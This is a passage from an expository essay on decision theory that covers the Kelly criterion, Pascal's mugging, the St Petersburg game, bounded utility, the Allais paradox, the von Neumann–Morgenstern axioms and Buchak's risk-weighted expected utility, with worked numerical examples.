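Houshalter answers that the word "utility" doesn't matter, and that we can speak of a "value function" instead. Someone may think, without having considered any gambles, that saving 2,000 people is exactly 200 times as good as saving ten. She can't learn from a definition of "utility" whether to rank gambles by the average number of lives saved. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes a related point about money. A person might value each extra penny equally and still dislike risk, although economists usually treat her dislike of risk as a sign that she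 values extra money less the more she has.

VincentYu's reply therefore defeats the objection only if a reasonable person's preferences always fit some utility function in the strict sense. She can then follow the averaging rule however cautious she is, but otherwise she has no such function to average. The definition of utility can't show whether reasonable preferences always fit one, so the reply also depends on the axioms.

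### The Kelly criterion

Several of the most alarming examples against averaging involve people who lose everything. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a startup that has a 20% chance of paying investors back tenfold and otherwise loses their money. On average, an investor doubles her stake. If she puts her whole fortune into such a startup ten times in a row, she can expect on average to end up with 1,024 times what she started with, but her chance of avoiding bankruptcy is only about one in ten million.

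One commenter on Houshalter's essay recommends the *Kelly criterion*, a rule for deciding what fraction of your wealth to stake. If p is the probability of winning and b is the profit on each dollar staked when you win, the fraction is

(p × (b + 1) − 1) ÷ b.

For the startup, p is 0.2 and b is 9, so the investor should stake one ninth of her fortune each time. A win then doubles her fortune and a loss reduces it by a ninth. If she wins two rounds out of ten, the expected number, she ends up 56% richer. For the $1 ticket, p is 0.01 and b is 199, so the fraction is 1/199, and someone with $199 should buy exactly one ticket.

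The rule works because an investor who reinvests her winnings multiplies her fortune in each round instead of adding to it. The logarithms of these multipliers add up, so the law of large numbers applies to them. The Kelly fraction maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth. In a long enough run of the same bet, she will therefore almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes a different fraction.

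Ross (1999) points out that maximising the growth rate is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. An investor with logarithmic utility who follows the Kelly criterion therefore maximises expected utility, even if she bets only once. Betting everything maximises expected utility only for someone who values her ten-billionth dollar as much as her first. Ross adds that people who recommend maximising the growth rate to everybody are in effect calling all other utility functions irrational.

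An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows that bankruptcy comes from reinvesting. An investor receives £100,000 every year for ten years. Each year she can put the money in a bank that pays no interest or in a new startup of this kind, and she never reinvests her profits. If she always chooses the startup, a single success will pay her at least as much as she would have had from banking all ten years' money. Her chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

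The commenter's example is a $1 ticket with a 1 in 90,000 chance of paying 100,000 times its price, offered to someone who has $10. The comment's calculation uses a payoff ten times too large. With the correct payoff, the Kelly stake is about a thousandth of a cent, so the person should refuse the ticket, as the commenter concluded.

The Kelly criterion is good advice for people who want their wealth to grow, but it doesn't answer Houshalter's objection. Its guarantee of greater wealth also holds only in the long run, so someone who bets only a few times can raise the same complaint. The argument about growth also doesn't apply to every kind of good, since a rescuer who saves ten people today can't stake them on tomorrow's rescue.

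### A lifetime of different bets

A defender of the long-run argument can also point out that the bets don't have to be alike. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reports that maximising expected utility across a series of different decisions is likely to give the highest total utility, as long as the decisions are independent and their probabilities and utilities aren't too extreme. Most people make thousands of small decisions about insurance, travel, purchases and the use of their time, even though few will be offered the same ticket a thousand times.

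This is a good reason not to judge each small gamble as if it were the only one. If someone refuses each of a thousand tickets because it will probably lose, she gains nothing, whereas buying them all would have given her a 93% chance of being ahead. Houshalter agrees that an agent shouldn't make her decisions in isolation, and wants her to choose one policy for all of them.

But the condition about extreme probabilities and utilities excludes the cases that trouble Houshalter most. Suppose the woman who buys a thousand $1 tickets also gets one chance to pay $1,000 for a one in a million chance of $2 billion. Paying would raise her expected total gain from $1,000 to $2,000, so if her utility is proportional to dollars, maximising expected utility requires it. But it would also reduce her chance of being ahead from 93% to about 42%, because she would almost certainly lose the $1,000 and then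 need at least eleven winning tickets instead of six. She would need about 693,000 similar long shots to have an even chance of winning at least one. If it is rational for her to pay, the reason can't be that her gains and losses will balance out over her lifetime.

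## Pascal's mugging: tiny probabilities of vast gains

In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks a woman for $5 and promises to bring about an enormous good by magic. The prize is far larger than in a gamble where someone pays $1,000 for a one in a million chance of $2 billion, but that gambler knows the prize exists, while the woman has only the stranger's word for it. She thinks there is one chance in a thousand trillion (10⁻¹⁵) that he can and will keep his promise. If the good has a utility of 10¹⁸, the promise has an expected utility of 10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁸ = 1,000, while her $5 has a utility of 5. She therefore maximises expected utility by paying, although she will almost certainly get nothing for her money.

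Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), where the stranger makes a threat instead of a promise. He says that unless he gets $5, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 has one more arrow and is far larger still.

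Such a number takes only a few symbols to write, which is a problem for *Solomonoff induction*, a well-known way of assigning probabilities. It makes precise the idea that simpler hypotheses are more probable, by measuring a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it and halving the probability for each extra binary digit. Adding another arrow makes the program only slightly longer, so it hardly lowers the probability, but it increases the number of victims by far more than enough to compensate.

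The name refers to Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite bliss outweighs any finite loss. A common reply is that some other god might reward atheists, so the infinities cancel. Yudkowsky thought this reply wouldn't work for finite numbers, because even the tiniest difference between the two probabilities would matter enormously. He was sure that he shouldn't pay, but couldn't satisfactorily explain why. He also worried that an AI built to maximise expected utility would take seriously a threat that a person would dismiss.

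*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Pascal resists at first, giving the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times what is in the wallet, but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times as much. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely he is to keep *any* promise he might make, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger now offers 10¹⁸ happy days for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet. By answering before he heard the offer, he committed himself to a probability that does not fall as the promise grows.

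### The St Petersburg game

In an older puzzle, the player knows the exact odds. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, credits it to Nicolaus Bernoulli. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays the player $2ⁿ, where n is the number of tosses. The probability that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected prize is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

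This sum is infinite. If the player's utility is proportional to dollars, she should pay any finite price for one game. Yet three players in four win $4 or less, and someone who pays $1 million has only one chance in 524,288 of getting her money back.

Logarithmic utility solves this version of the puzzle. If we use logarithms to base 2 and ignore what the player already owns, the prizes have utilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The expected utility is then 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2, which is the utility of $4. But if the prize on toss n is 2 to the power of 2ⁿ dollars, the utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again. For any utility function without an upper limit, some series of prizes makes the expected utility infinite.

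Richard Jeffrey answered that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is lying, because nobody has an unlimited bank. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that Pascal's mugging is the deeper problem because the mugger doesn't have to show that he can pay. His argument needs only a small chance that he will. We can also imagine anyone we meet silently making such an offer, so the problem arises even without a coin toss.

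### When no act has an expected utility

If the woman takes every imaginable mugger into account, she may be unable to calculate an expected utility at all. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved this for an agent that feeds numbers into an unknown environment and cares about the numbers that come back. It has tried some inputs and is considering a new one. De Blanc makes these assumptions:

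- The agent gives a positive probability to every rule that a computer program could follow and that fits what it has seen.
- Some program can calculate a positive lower bound for each of these probabilities.
- The agent's utilities have no limit in size, and some program can calculate a lower bound on their size that has no limit either.

He proves that the new input then has no expected utility.

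The proof uses a function B(n), defined as the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs when all computer programs are listed in order. B(n) exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many n. For each program that produces an output, there is a hypothesis that the environment behaves as it has so far and then returns something whose utility is at least as large as that output. A program can calculate a lower bound for the probability of each such hypothesis, so it can also calculate a utility large enough that multiplying it by the probability gives at least 1. B(n) exceeds this utility for infinitely many n. Infinitely many terms in the sum of probability times utility are therefore at least 1 in size, so the sum cannot converge to a finite value.

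This result is worse than having to pay the stranger. If both gains and losses are unlimited, the woman can't rank paying above refusing, or either above burning her money. Reading "if I do this" differently doesn't help as long as her probabilities still meet de Blanc's conditions.

De Blanc's second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extends the result to agents that choose policies and interact with the environment repeatedly. He assumes that their utility depends only on what they perceive, which he admits is questionable. This is like caring about how your family appears to you rather than about your family. He mentions four ways to avoid the result: letting utility depend on more than perceptions, using a utility function that no program can calculate, considering fewer hypotheses, or limiting utility.

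### Muggers who know their victims

Suppose the stranger makes his promise to every passer-by. The woman's payment is no evidence about his powers, and he hasn't predicted her answer, so causal, evidential and timeless decision theorists agree, as they do about a single lottery ticket. They all compare an expected gain of 1,000 with a loss of 5 and tell her to pay.

The theories can disagree if the mugger makes threats and chooses his victims. Suppose he tells a victim that he will destroy a good worth 10¹⁸ unless she pays, and she thinks there is a 10⁻¹⁵ chance that he can and will. Her expected loss from refusing is then 1,000. Suppose also that he threatens everyone who would pay and, by mistake, one in 1,000 of those who would refuse.

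| Her policy | Chance that he threatens her | Average cost if he does | Average cost of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 |

Once she has received the threat, a causal decision theorist compares 1,000 with 5 and tells her to pay. An evidential decision theorist gives the same advice if refusing would be no evidence about his powers, as does a timeless decision theorist who takes the threat as given. A functional decision theorist ranks policies using the odds from before the threat and tells her to refuse, as in the earlier blackmail case.

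This protects her only from moderate threats. If the stranger threatens a good worth 10¹⁹ instead, the policy of refusing loses 10 on average, so she should pay. Unless his predictions are perfect, he can always make a threat large enough that she should pay.

Promises are different, because someone who would pay has no reason to avoid offers. On the original figures, accepting one gains her 1,000 − 5 = 995 in expectation. She may also attract tricksters, but all three theories can take account of them. If there are 1,000 tricksters for every stranger with the original chance of delivering, the chance that a given stranger will deliver is about 10⁻¹⁸. The promise is then worth about 1, less than the 5 she would pay, so all three theories tell her to refuse. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post warns that anyone could exploit a person who is known to pay. Causal decision theorists count that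 loss too, because paying would cause it, but a large enough promise outweighs even the loss of everything she owns.

None of this helps when there is no mugger. Suppose that by giving $5 to a research project, the woman would add 10⁻¹⁵ to the probability of a benefit to later generations worth 10¹⁸. Nobody has predicted her choice, and all three theories tell her to give the money. In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) describes such a case, in which a man in a pub asks for a pint by appealing to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it. *Against Expected Utility* points out that people who look for a reason not to pay the mugger often miss this general problem.

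### Limiting utility

De Blanc calls a limit on utility perhaps the simplest solution. If no outcome has a utility above 10¹², the stranger's promise is worth at most 10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹² = 0.001, so the woman keeps her $5. Every act also has a finite expected utility, and she can keep following the averaging rule.

Kosonen notes that the usual conditions on preferences, such as those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, imply a limit on utility. One condition, *continuity*, requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is worse than Y. Suppose X is the St Petersburg game, Y is $100 and Z is nothing. If utility is proportional to dollars, even a one in a billion chance of playing the game has infinite expected utility, so every such gamble is better than $100, which violates continuity. The argument assumes that the conditions apply to gambles with infinitely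 many possible outcomes. A commenter on *Against Expected Utility* observes that one could instead exclude gambles without finite expected utility.

Houshalter objects that a limit on utility makes people ignore large benefits even when they are likely. If utility levels off at around 1,000 lives, saving 2,000 people might be only 0.001% better than saving 1,000. An agent who could save 1,000 for certain would then refuse a 99% chance of saving 2,000, because 0.99 × 1.00001 is less than 1. Some commenters reply that this limit is far too low.

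With a higher limit, the difficulty arises only for much larger numbers. Suppose saving n lives has a utility of 10¹² × n ÷ (n + 10¹²), which never reaches 10¹². Saving 2,000 people is then almost twice as good as saving 1,000, so the agent prefers a 99% chance of saving 2,000 to a certainty of saving 1,000. But she would turn down a 99% chance of saving 2 × 10¹⁵ people in favour of a certainty of saving 10¹⁵, because doubling the number adds only about 0.05% to the utility. One commenter thinks such caution is right when the numbers are large enough. Houshalter tentatively disagrees, and would accept a 1% risk of extinction to make a flourishing civilisation vastly larger.

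The limit can't be too high either. If the limit is 10¹⁷, the stranger's promise is worth up to 100, so the woman should pay. Even if it is 10¹², she should pay a stranger who has a one in a billion chance of producing a good worth close to the limit.

Kosonen finds another problem for people who measure the value of an outcome by adding up everyone's well-being. If they limit utility, they will sometimes choose an option that is worse for some people and better for nobody. For example, suppose a trillion people can each have one extra happy year for certain, or a single coin toss can decide whether they all get 2.2 years or nothing. If we measure each person's prospects by the number of happy years she can expect, the toss is better for everyone, because it gives her 1.1 years on average. But if n in the formula above stands for happy years, people who limit utility will choose the certain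 year, because its utility is 0.5 × 10¹² and the expected utility of the toss is only about 0.34 × 10¹².

A limit on utility also doesn't guarantee that there is a best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines this problem for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers all computable environments. The paper requires utility to be *continuous*. Roughly, this means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they are identical for long enough. Without this condition, an agent may have a task that it should do eventually but that is always better done one step later. Suppose doing the task at step t is worth 1 − 1/(t + 1) and never doing it is worth 0. Utility never exceeds 1, but whichever step the agent picks, the next would be better.

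### Doubting larger promises more

Another response is to assign lower probabilities to larger promises. If the woman never assigns a probability above 1/U to a promise of utility U, no single promise is worth more than 1 unit of expected utility to her, so she never pays $5.

Hiller and Hasan continue Bostrom's dialogue to show how a mugger could get round this. Their Pascal thinks a promise of x days of bliss has a probability of 1 ÷ (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)) of being kept, so every promise has an expected value of less than a millionth of a day. He also thinks the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2ˣ, so before he hears the promise, he values the offer at only about two billionths of a day.

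The mugger then says that 2ˣ colleagues are silently promising the same number of days, which cancels the factor of 1/2ˣ. For large x, each possible promise now adds nearly a millionth of a day to the total, and infinitely many such amounts add up to infinity. Pascal can't solve the problem by doubting that the colleagues exist, because an infinite sum multiplied by a tiny probability is still infinite. He can make the sum finite by letting his probabilities fall exponentially, but he admits that his only reason for doing so is to avoid handing over his wallet.

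The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason for doubt. Only one person in N can be in a unique position to decide the fate of N others, so the woman should think it very unlikely that she is that person. This reasoning doesn't apply if the stranger promises a vast good to her alone. It would also require her to reject overwhelming evidence that she could affect so many people.

Yudkowsky considered lowering the probability of any hypothesis that requires an enormous amount of computation. But he asked whether he would then have to conclude that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, which would take less computation than real ones. Houshalter argues more generally that how likely an event is shouldn't depend on how much someone cares about it, and that a person who distorts her beliefs for this reason will accept bad bets. De Blanc's theorem also restricts this response.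 If utility has no limit and the agent considers every computable hypothesis, her probabilities must sometimes fall below any positive lower bound that a program could calculate.

### Treating small probabilities as zero

The woman could instead ignore any probability below a threshold, such as one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). She would then treat the stranger's promise as worthless and keep her $5. Philosophers call this policy *Nicolausian discounting*, after Nicolaus Bernoulli.

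One difficulty is that we can divide any likely event into very unlikely ones. Hiller and Hasan's mugger points out that he might knock Pascal unconscious in ten seconds plus one quadrillionth of a second, or plus two quadrillionths, and so on. Each possibility is too unlikely to count, but Pascal would be foolish to ignore them all. He therefore needs a rule for grouping possibilities before he applies the threshold. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any procedure for separating the harmless cases from the problematic ones either gives advice as extreme as the averaging rule's or leads to circular preferences.

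Kosonen studies whether others could use a *money pump* to exploit someone who ignores small probabilities. A money pump is a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. She thinks the pump based on the independence axiom, which the Allais choices will test, is a difficult challenge for this response to Pascal's mugging.

To see how such a pump could work, suppose a ticket has a 2 × 10⁻¹² chance of producing a good worth 10¹⁸. The chance is above the threshold, so the woman prefers the ticket to $5. But she prefers a 1/4 chance of getting $5 to a 1/4 chance of getting the ticket, because a 1/4 chance of the ticket gives her only a 5 × 10⁻¹³ chance of the good, and she ignores chances that small.

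Suppose she starts with a 1/4 chance of getting the ticket. A trader charges her 10 cents to replace the ticket with $5 as the prize. If she wins the $5, he offers to swap it for the ticket if she pays another 10 cents, and she accepts. She ends up with the ticket if she won and nothing if she lost, as if she had never traded, but she has paid at least 10 cents.

She can avoid this loss by foreseeing the second trade and refusing the first. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, however, some pumps work even on people who look ahead, and making a plan and sticking to it is not a satisfactory defence. By contrast, people who maximise expected utility can avoid exploitation by looking ahead.

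### Rewards for refusing

Hiller and Hasan's own solution lets the woman keep her utilities and the averaging rule. They adapt a reply to Pascal's wager, that another god might reward atheists. The stranger has drawn her attention to the possibility that she will get a vast reward if she pays, but some other visitor with magical powers might give her the same reward for refusing. If she has no reason to think either more likely, the two possibilities cancel out, and paying just loses her $5.

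Yudkowsky had already objected that such possibilities might not cancel exactly. On the original figures, refusing maximises expected utility only if paying makes the reward no more than 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ more likely. So if the reward has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ when she pays, its probability when she refuses can be at most 0.5% lower. If the stranger promises 10²⁴ instead, it can be at most five parts in a billion lower.

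The mugger's promise may seem to favour paying, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan reply that a being with unlimited powers would hardly need to ask for a wallet, so the request is evidence that the mugger has no such powers. They also say that someone in Pascal's position has no grounds for ranking one set of strange possibilities above the other. That is a good reason not to pay someone who offers only his word as evidence. But it depends on judging that the two sets balance, and the larger the promise, the more precisely they must balance.

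The solution applies only where the possibilities are symmetrical. Hiller and Hasan don't think Pascal should ignore the small chance that his car's emissions will make the climate worse, because leaving the car at home carries no matching risk. The same applies to the $5 for research if we understand how the money would help and know of nothing comparable that would happen if the woman kept it. They think some of the long-term risks that Balfour discusses cancel out, but their reply to him works only for those risks.

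### A chain of good trades

Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something enormously better. A *timid* theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A *non-transitive* theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Francis's *Summary* gives everyday examples of the first two: it is reckless to borrow from a loan shark because your lottery ticket might win, and timid to stay at home without toilet paper for fear of traffic.

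To see why, imagine that the woman can save one life for certain and is then offered a series of trades. Each trade multiplies the number of lives by ten but cuts her chance of success by 1%, from 100% to 99%, then to 98.01%, and so on. Each trade looks good. But after 3,437 of them, her chance of saving 10³⁴³⁷ people is less than 10⁻¹⁵, and she will almost certainly save nobody. If every trade is an improvement, transitivity implies that this last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. To deny that, she must either refuse one of the trades or give up transitivity. If she gives up transitivity and prefers the original certainty to the last gamble, she could trade her way back to where she started, and someone could charge her a small fee for every trade.

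Someone who accepts the whole chain should also pay the mugger. One commenter on *Against Expected Utility* says that an agent with unlimited utility would do this, and that it seems irrational to us because such agents are so unlike people. Kosonen's story shows how much harm this can do. Every fifty years, Satan offers to toss a biased coin. Tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of agony, and heads creates a thousand googolplex happy planets. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) The chance that at least one of the 20 million tosses lands heads is one in a googolplex. The series produces 1,000 happy planets on average, so Pascal accepts, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years. Repeating the gamble doesn't help, because refusing every time is overwhelmingly likely to turn out better.

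Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) considers a more modest defence for people who accept the averaging rule. In another continuation of Bostrom's story, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility, and the two discuss how far this would help him plan to avoid future muggings.

Limiting utility and ignoring small probabilities are both timid responses, but they stop the chain at very different points. With the utility function used above, the woman makes 14 trades and then has an 87% chance of saving 10¹⁴ people. She refuses the next trade, and would do so even if it offered far more than ten times as many lives, because she is already within 1% of the limit. If she values every life equally and ignores chances below one in a trillion, she stops only after 2,749 trades, having given up a certain rescue for a chance of barely one in a trillion.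 A limit on utility therefore prevents recklessness much better than this threshold does, and it makes her timid only when trillions of lives are at stake.

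## The Allais choices: the axioms behind averaging

People reject averaging even when the probabilities are too large to ignore. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices. In the first, a woman chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, she chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million.

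Most people prefer the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common justification for such choices is that a small risk of getting nothing is hard to accept when you could have had a fortune for certain, but matters much less when you will probably get nothing anyway.

No utilities fit this pattern. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who maximises expected utility prefers the sure million only if

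u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0). She prefers the 10% chance only if

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(0) gives 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1), which contradicts the previous result.

If someone refuses a single lottery ticket, a defender of averaging can say that extra money matters less to her as she gets richer. That explanation fails for the Allais choices, because they contradict averaging whatever utilities she assigns to the three outcomes.

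In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed presents the choices as bets on a number between 1 and 100, which makes it easier to see what they have in common.

| | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Three-way gamble | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 10% chance | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

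In each choice, the woman's decision makes a difference only if the number is 11 or less. For those numbers, the top two rows are the same as the bottom two. The choices differ only in what she gets for numbers 12 to 100, which doesn't depend on her decision.

### Four conditions on preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences among gambles fit the averaging rule, for some utility function, exactly when they meet four conditions, or *axioms*:

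- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity*: if B is between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to one with the same chance of B, as long as the gambles are otherwise the same.

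Stefánsson lists a further axiom, which people often forget, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. Under this axiom, two gambles are equally good if they give the same prizes with the same overall probabilities, even if one takes several steps and the other only one.

Philosophers have questioned most of these conditions. It isn't obvious that a reasonable person must be able to compare teaching two more people to read with helping two more people to reach the age of sixty. Continuity seems to imply that you should accept some risk of death to gain $10. Many people say they would never do this, though they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

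The Allais pattern violates independence. Let G be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. The three-way gamble is an 11% chance of G and an 89% chance of $1 million. The sure million is the same gamble with G replaced by $1 million. In the other choice, the 10% chance of $5 million is equivalent to an 11% chance of G, and the alternative is an 11% chance of $1 million. If the woman prefers $1 million to G, independence requires her to choose the sure million and the 11% chance. If she prefers G, it requires her to choose the three-way gamble and the 10% chance.

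### How the axioms lead to an average

Suppose a woman who meets the conditions is indifferent between $1 million for certain and a 95% chance of $5 million. By independence, we can replace every $1 million prize with a 95% chance of $5 million without making any of her options better or worse. The sure million becomes a 95% chance of $5 million, and the three-way gamble becomes a 0.89 × 0.95 + 0.10 = 94.55% chance of it. The 11% chance of $1 million becomes a 0.11 × 0.95 = 10.45% chance of $5 million, while the alternative is still a 10% chance.

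Each option now gives some chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing, so she should choose the one with the higher chance. She takes the sure million and the 11% chance of a million. If she had been indifferent between a sure million and a chance of $5 million below 10/11, or about 91%, she would have rejected both.

On a scale where winning nothing is worth 0 and winning $5 million is worth 1, these percentages are the options' expected utilities. An expected utility can therefore be understood as the chance of winning the best prize in a single draw. The main reply to the objection that averaging makes sense only in the long run is that, on this reading, the gamble doesn't have to be repeated until gains and losses cancel out.

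The philosopher Lara Buchak explains a limit of this reply in her handbook chapter *Decision Theory*. "Maximise expected utility" can mean that you should maximise the average of the utilities you already have, or that your preferences should fit the average of *some* utility function. The theorem supports only the second requirement. A rescuer who values each life equally doesn't have to rank gambles by the average number of lives saved, as long as her preferences meet the axioms.

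The theorem also gives someone who rejects an axiom no reason to accept its conclusion. Houshalter rejects independence, so the dispute is now whether a rational person can violate it, rather than how often a person bets.

### Which probabilities to average with

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities in each gamble as given. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential decision theorist regards one-boxing as a 99% chance of $1 million. A causal decision theorist who thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty regards it as a 50% chance. The theorem applies to preferences among gambles but doesn't determine which gamble one-boxing is, so a one-boxer and a two-boxer can both meet all four conditions.

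In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a theorem that derives an agent's probabilities as well as her utilities from her preferences. His counterpart to independence is the *sure-thing principle*, under which she ignores any state where the acts she is comparing have the same outcome. Savage gives each state the same probability whatever the agent does. As Buchak points out, this gives correct results only if the states don't depend on the acts, so his theory is in effect a kind of causal decision theory. Lewis saw his own rule, which uses dependency hypotheses, as a return to Savage's approach.

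Jeffrey used a representation theorem by Ethan Bolker for evidential decision theory. Brad Armendt published one for causal decision theory in 1986, but James Joyce found the existing results inadequate. He thought the lack of an adequate theorem was causal decision theory's main weakness and seemed to favour evidential decision theory.

Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, removed this apparent advantage with a theorem that can serve as a foundation for both evidential and causal decision theory. He starts from how probable an agent finds things, and what she prefers, on a supposition. His conditions allow her to suppose an act either as a piece of news, which leads to the evidential theory, or as a change that leaves unchanged whatever the act can't affect, which leads to the causal theory.

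Timeless decision theory has no well-known representation theorem of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares try to use Joyce's, but Schwarz's objection about incoherent beliefs casts doubt on that attempt.

In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, Halpern and Piermont show how to work out a person's causal judgements from her preferences among interventions, if those preferences meet certain axioms. Their result might be a starting point for a timeless version, since timeless decision theorists also intervene on a graph. But someone would still have to show that the axioms are reasonable when the intervention is mathematically impossible.

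This gap concerns where a timeless decision theorist gets her probabilities. Once she has them, von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument for averaging applies to her as much as to anyone else.

### Giving more weight to worse outcomes

Buchak accepts the Allais pattern as rational and changes the averaging rule to fit it. She argues that people can be cautious for two reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one coffee drinker can't tolerate more than one cup. Another would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, but cares a lot about being guaranteed at least one. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. If both maximise expected utility, the second cup must be worth less than the first to each of them, which is false of the second drinker.

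Under Buchak's rule, *risk-weighted expected utility*, we list the possible utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. We start with the worst, which the agent is sure to get at least. Then we add each improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on her chance of getting at least that much:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

Here p₂ is the probability of getting u₂ or better, p₃ is the probability of getting u₃ or better, and so on. The function r expresses her attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she is cautious, because a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of the improvement's value.

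Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The three-way gamble gives the woman a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so with squared weights it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.

| | Expected utility | With r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 | 1 |
| Three-way gamble | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
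| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The last column fits the Allais pattern. Reducing the chance of getting at least $1 million from 100% to 99% lowers its weight by 0.0199, while reducing it from 11% to 10% lowers its weight by only 0.0021. Losing one percentage point therefore matters more than nine times as much when the chance starts at 100% as when it starts at 11%.

Under squared weights, a gamble is worth the average result you would get if you played it twice and kept the worse outcome. Someone whose utility is proportional to dollars can therefore refuse one $1 ticket with a 1% chance of $200, but buy a thousand. The single ticket is worth −1 + 0.01² × 200 = −$0.98 to her. A thousand tickets are worth about $650, because the worse of two such runs usually makes a profit. She has the preferences that Houshalter's objection makes attractive, but she doesn't need to appeal to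 the long run to justify them.

Buchak's rule also avoids a result that the economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000. Suppose someone who maximises expected utility would always refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich she was. Rabin showed that she must then refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount. To explain her caution about $100, her utility function has to bend so sharply that very large prizes add almost no utility. Someone who follows Buchak's rule with squared weights and values every dollar equally also refuses the small bet, which is worth −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −$47.50 to her, but she accepts the larger one if the prize is above $3,000.

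The economist John Quiggin had proposed the same formula in 1982 to describe how people choose, and Buchak defended it as a rational way to choose. She requires r to be continuous and strictly increasing from 0 to 1. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains that improving any possible outcome therefore always makes a gamble better. This isn't true if options are compared only by their worst outcomes. Easwaran shows that if r can rise to infinity, an agent can give the worst outcome priority over all the others and still count improvements to the others.

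### Newcomb's problem with squared weights

We can apply Buchak's rule to Newcomb's problem, with one unit of utility per dollar and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Using evidential probabilities, one-boxing is worth 0.99² × 1,000,000 = $980,100. Two-boxing guarantees $1,000 and has a 1% chance of another $1,000,000, so it is worth 1,000 + 0.01² × 1,000,000 = $1,100.

If a causal decision theorist assigns probability p to the box being full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p² and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p² + 1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of p. The table uses p = 0.5 for the causal figures.

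| | Averaging | Squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential probabilities, one box | $990,000 | $980,100 |
| Evidential probabilities, both boxes | $11,000 | $1,100 |
| Causal probabilities, one box | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Causal probabilities, both boxes | $501,000 | $251,000 |

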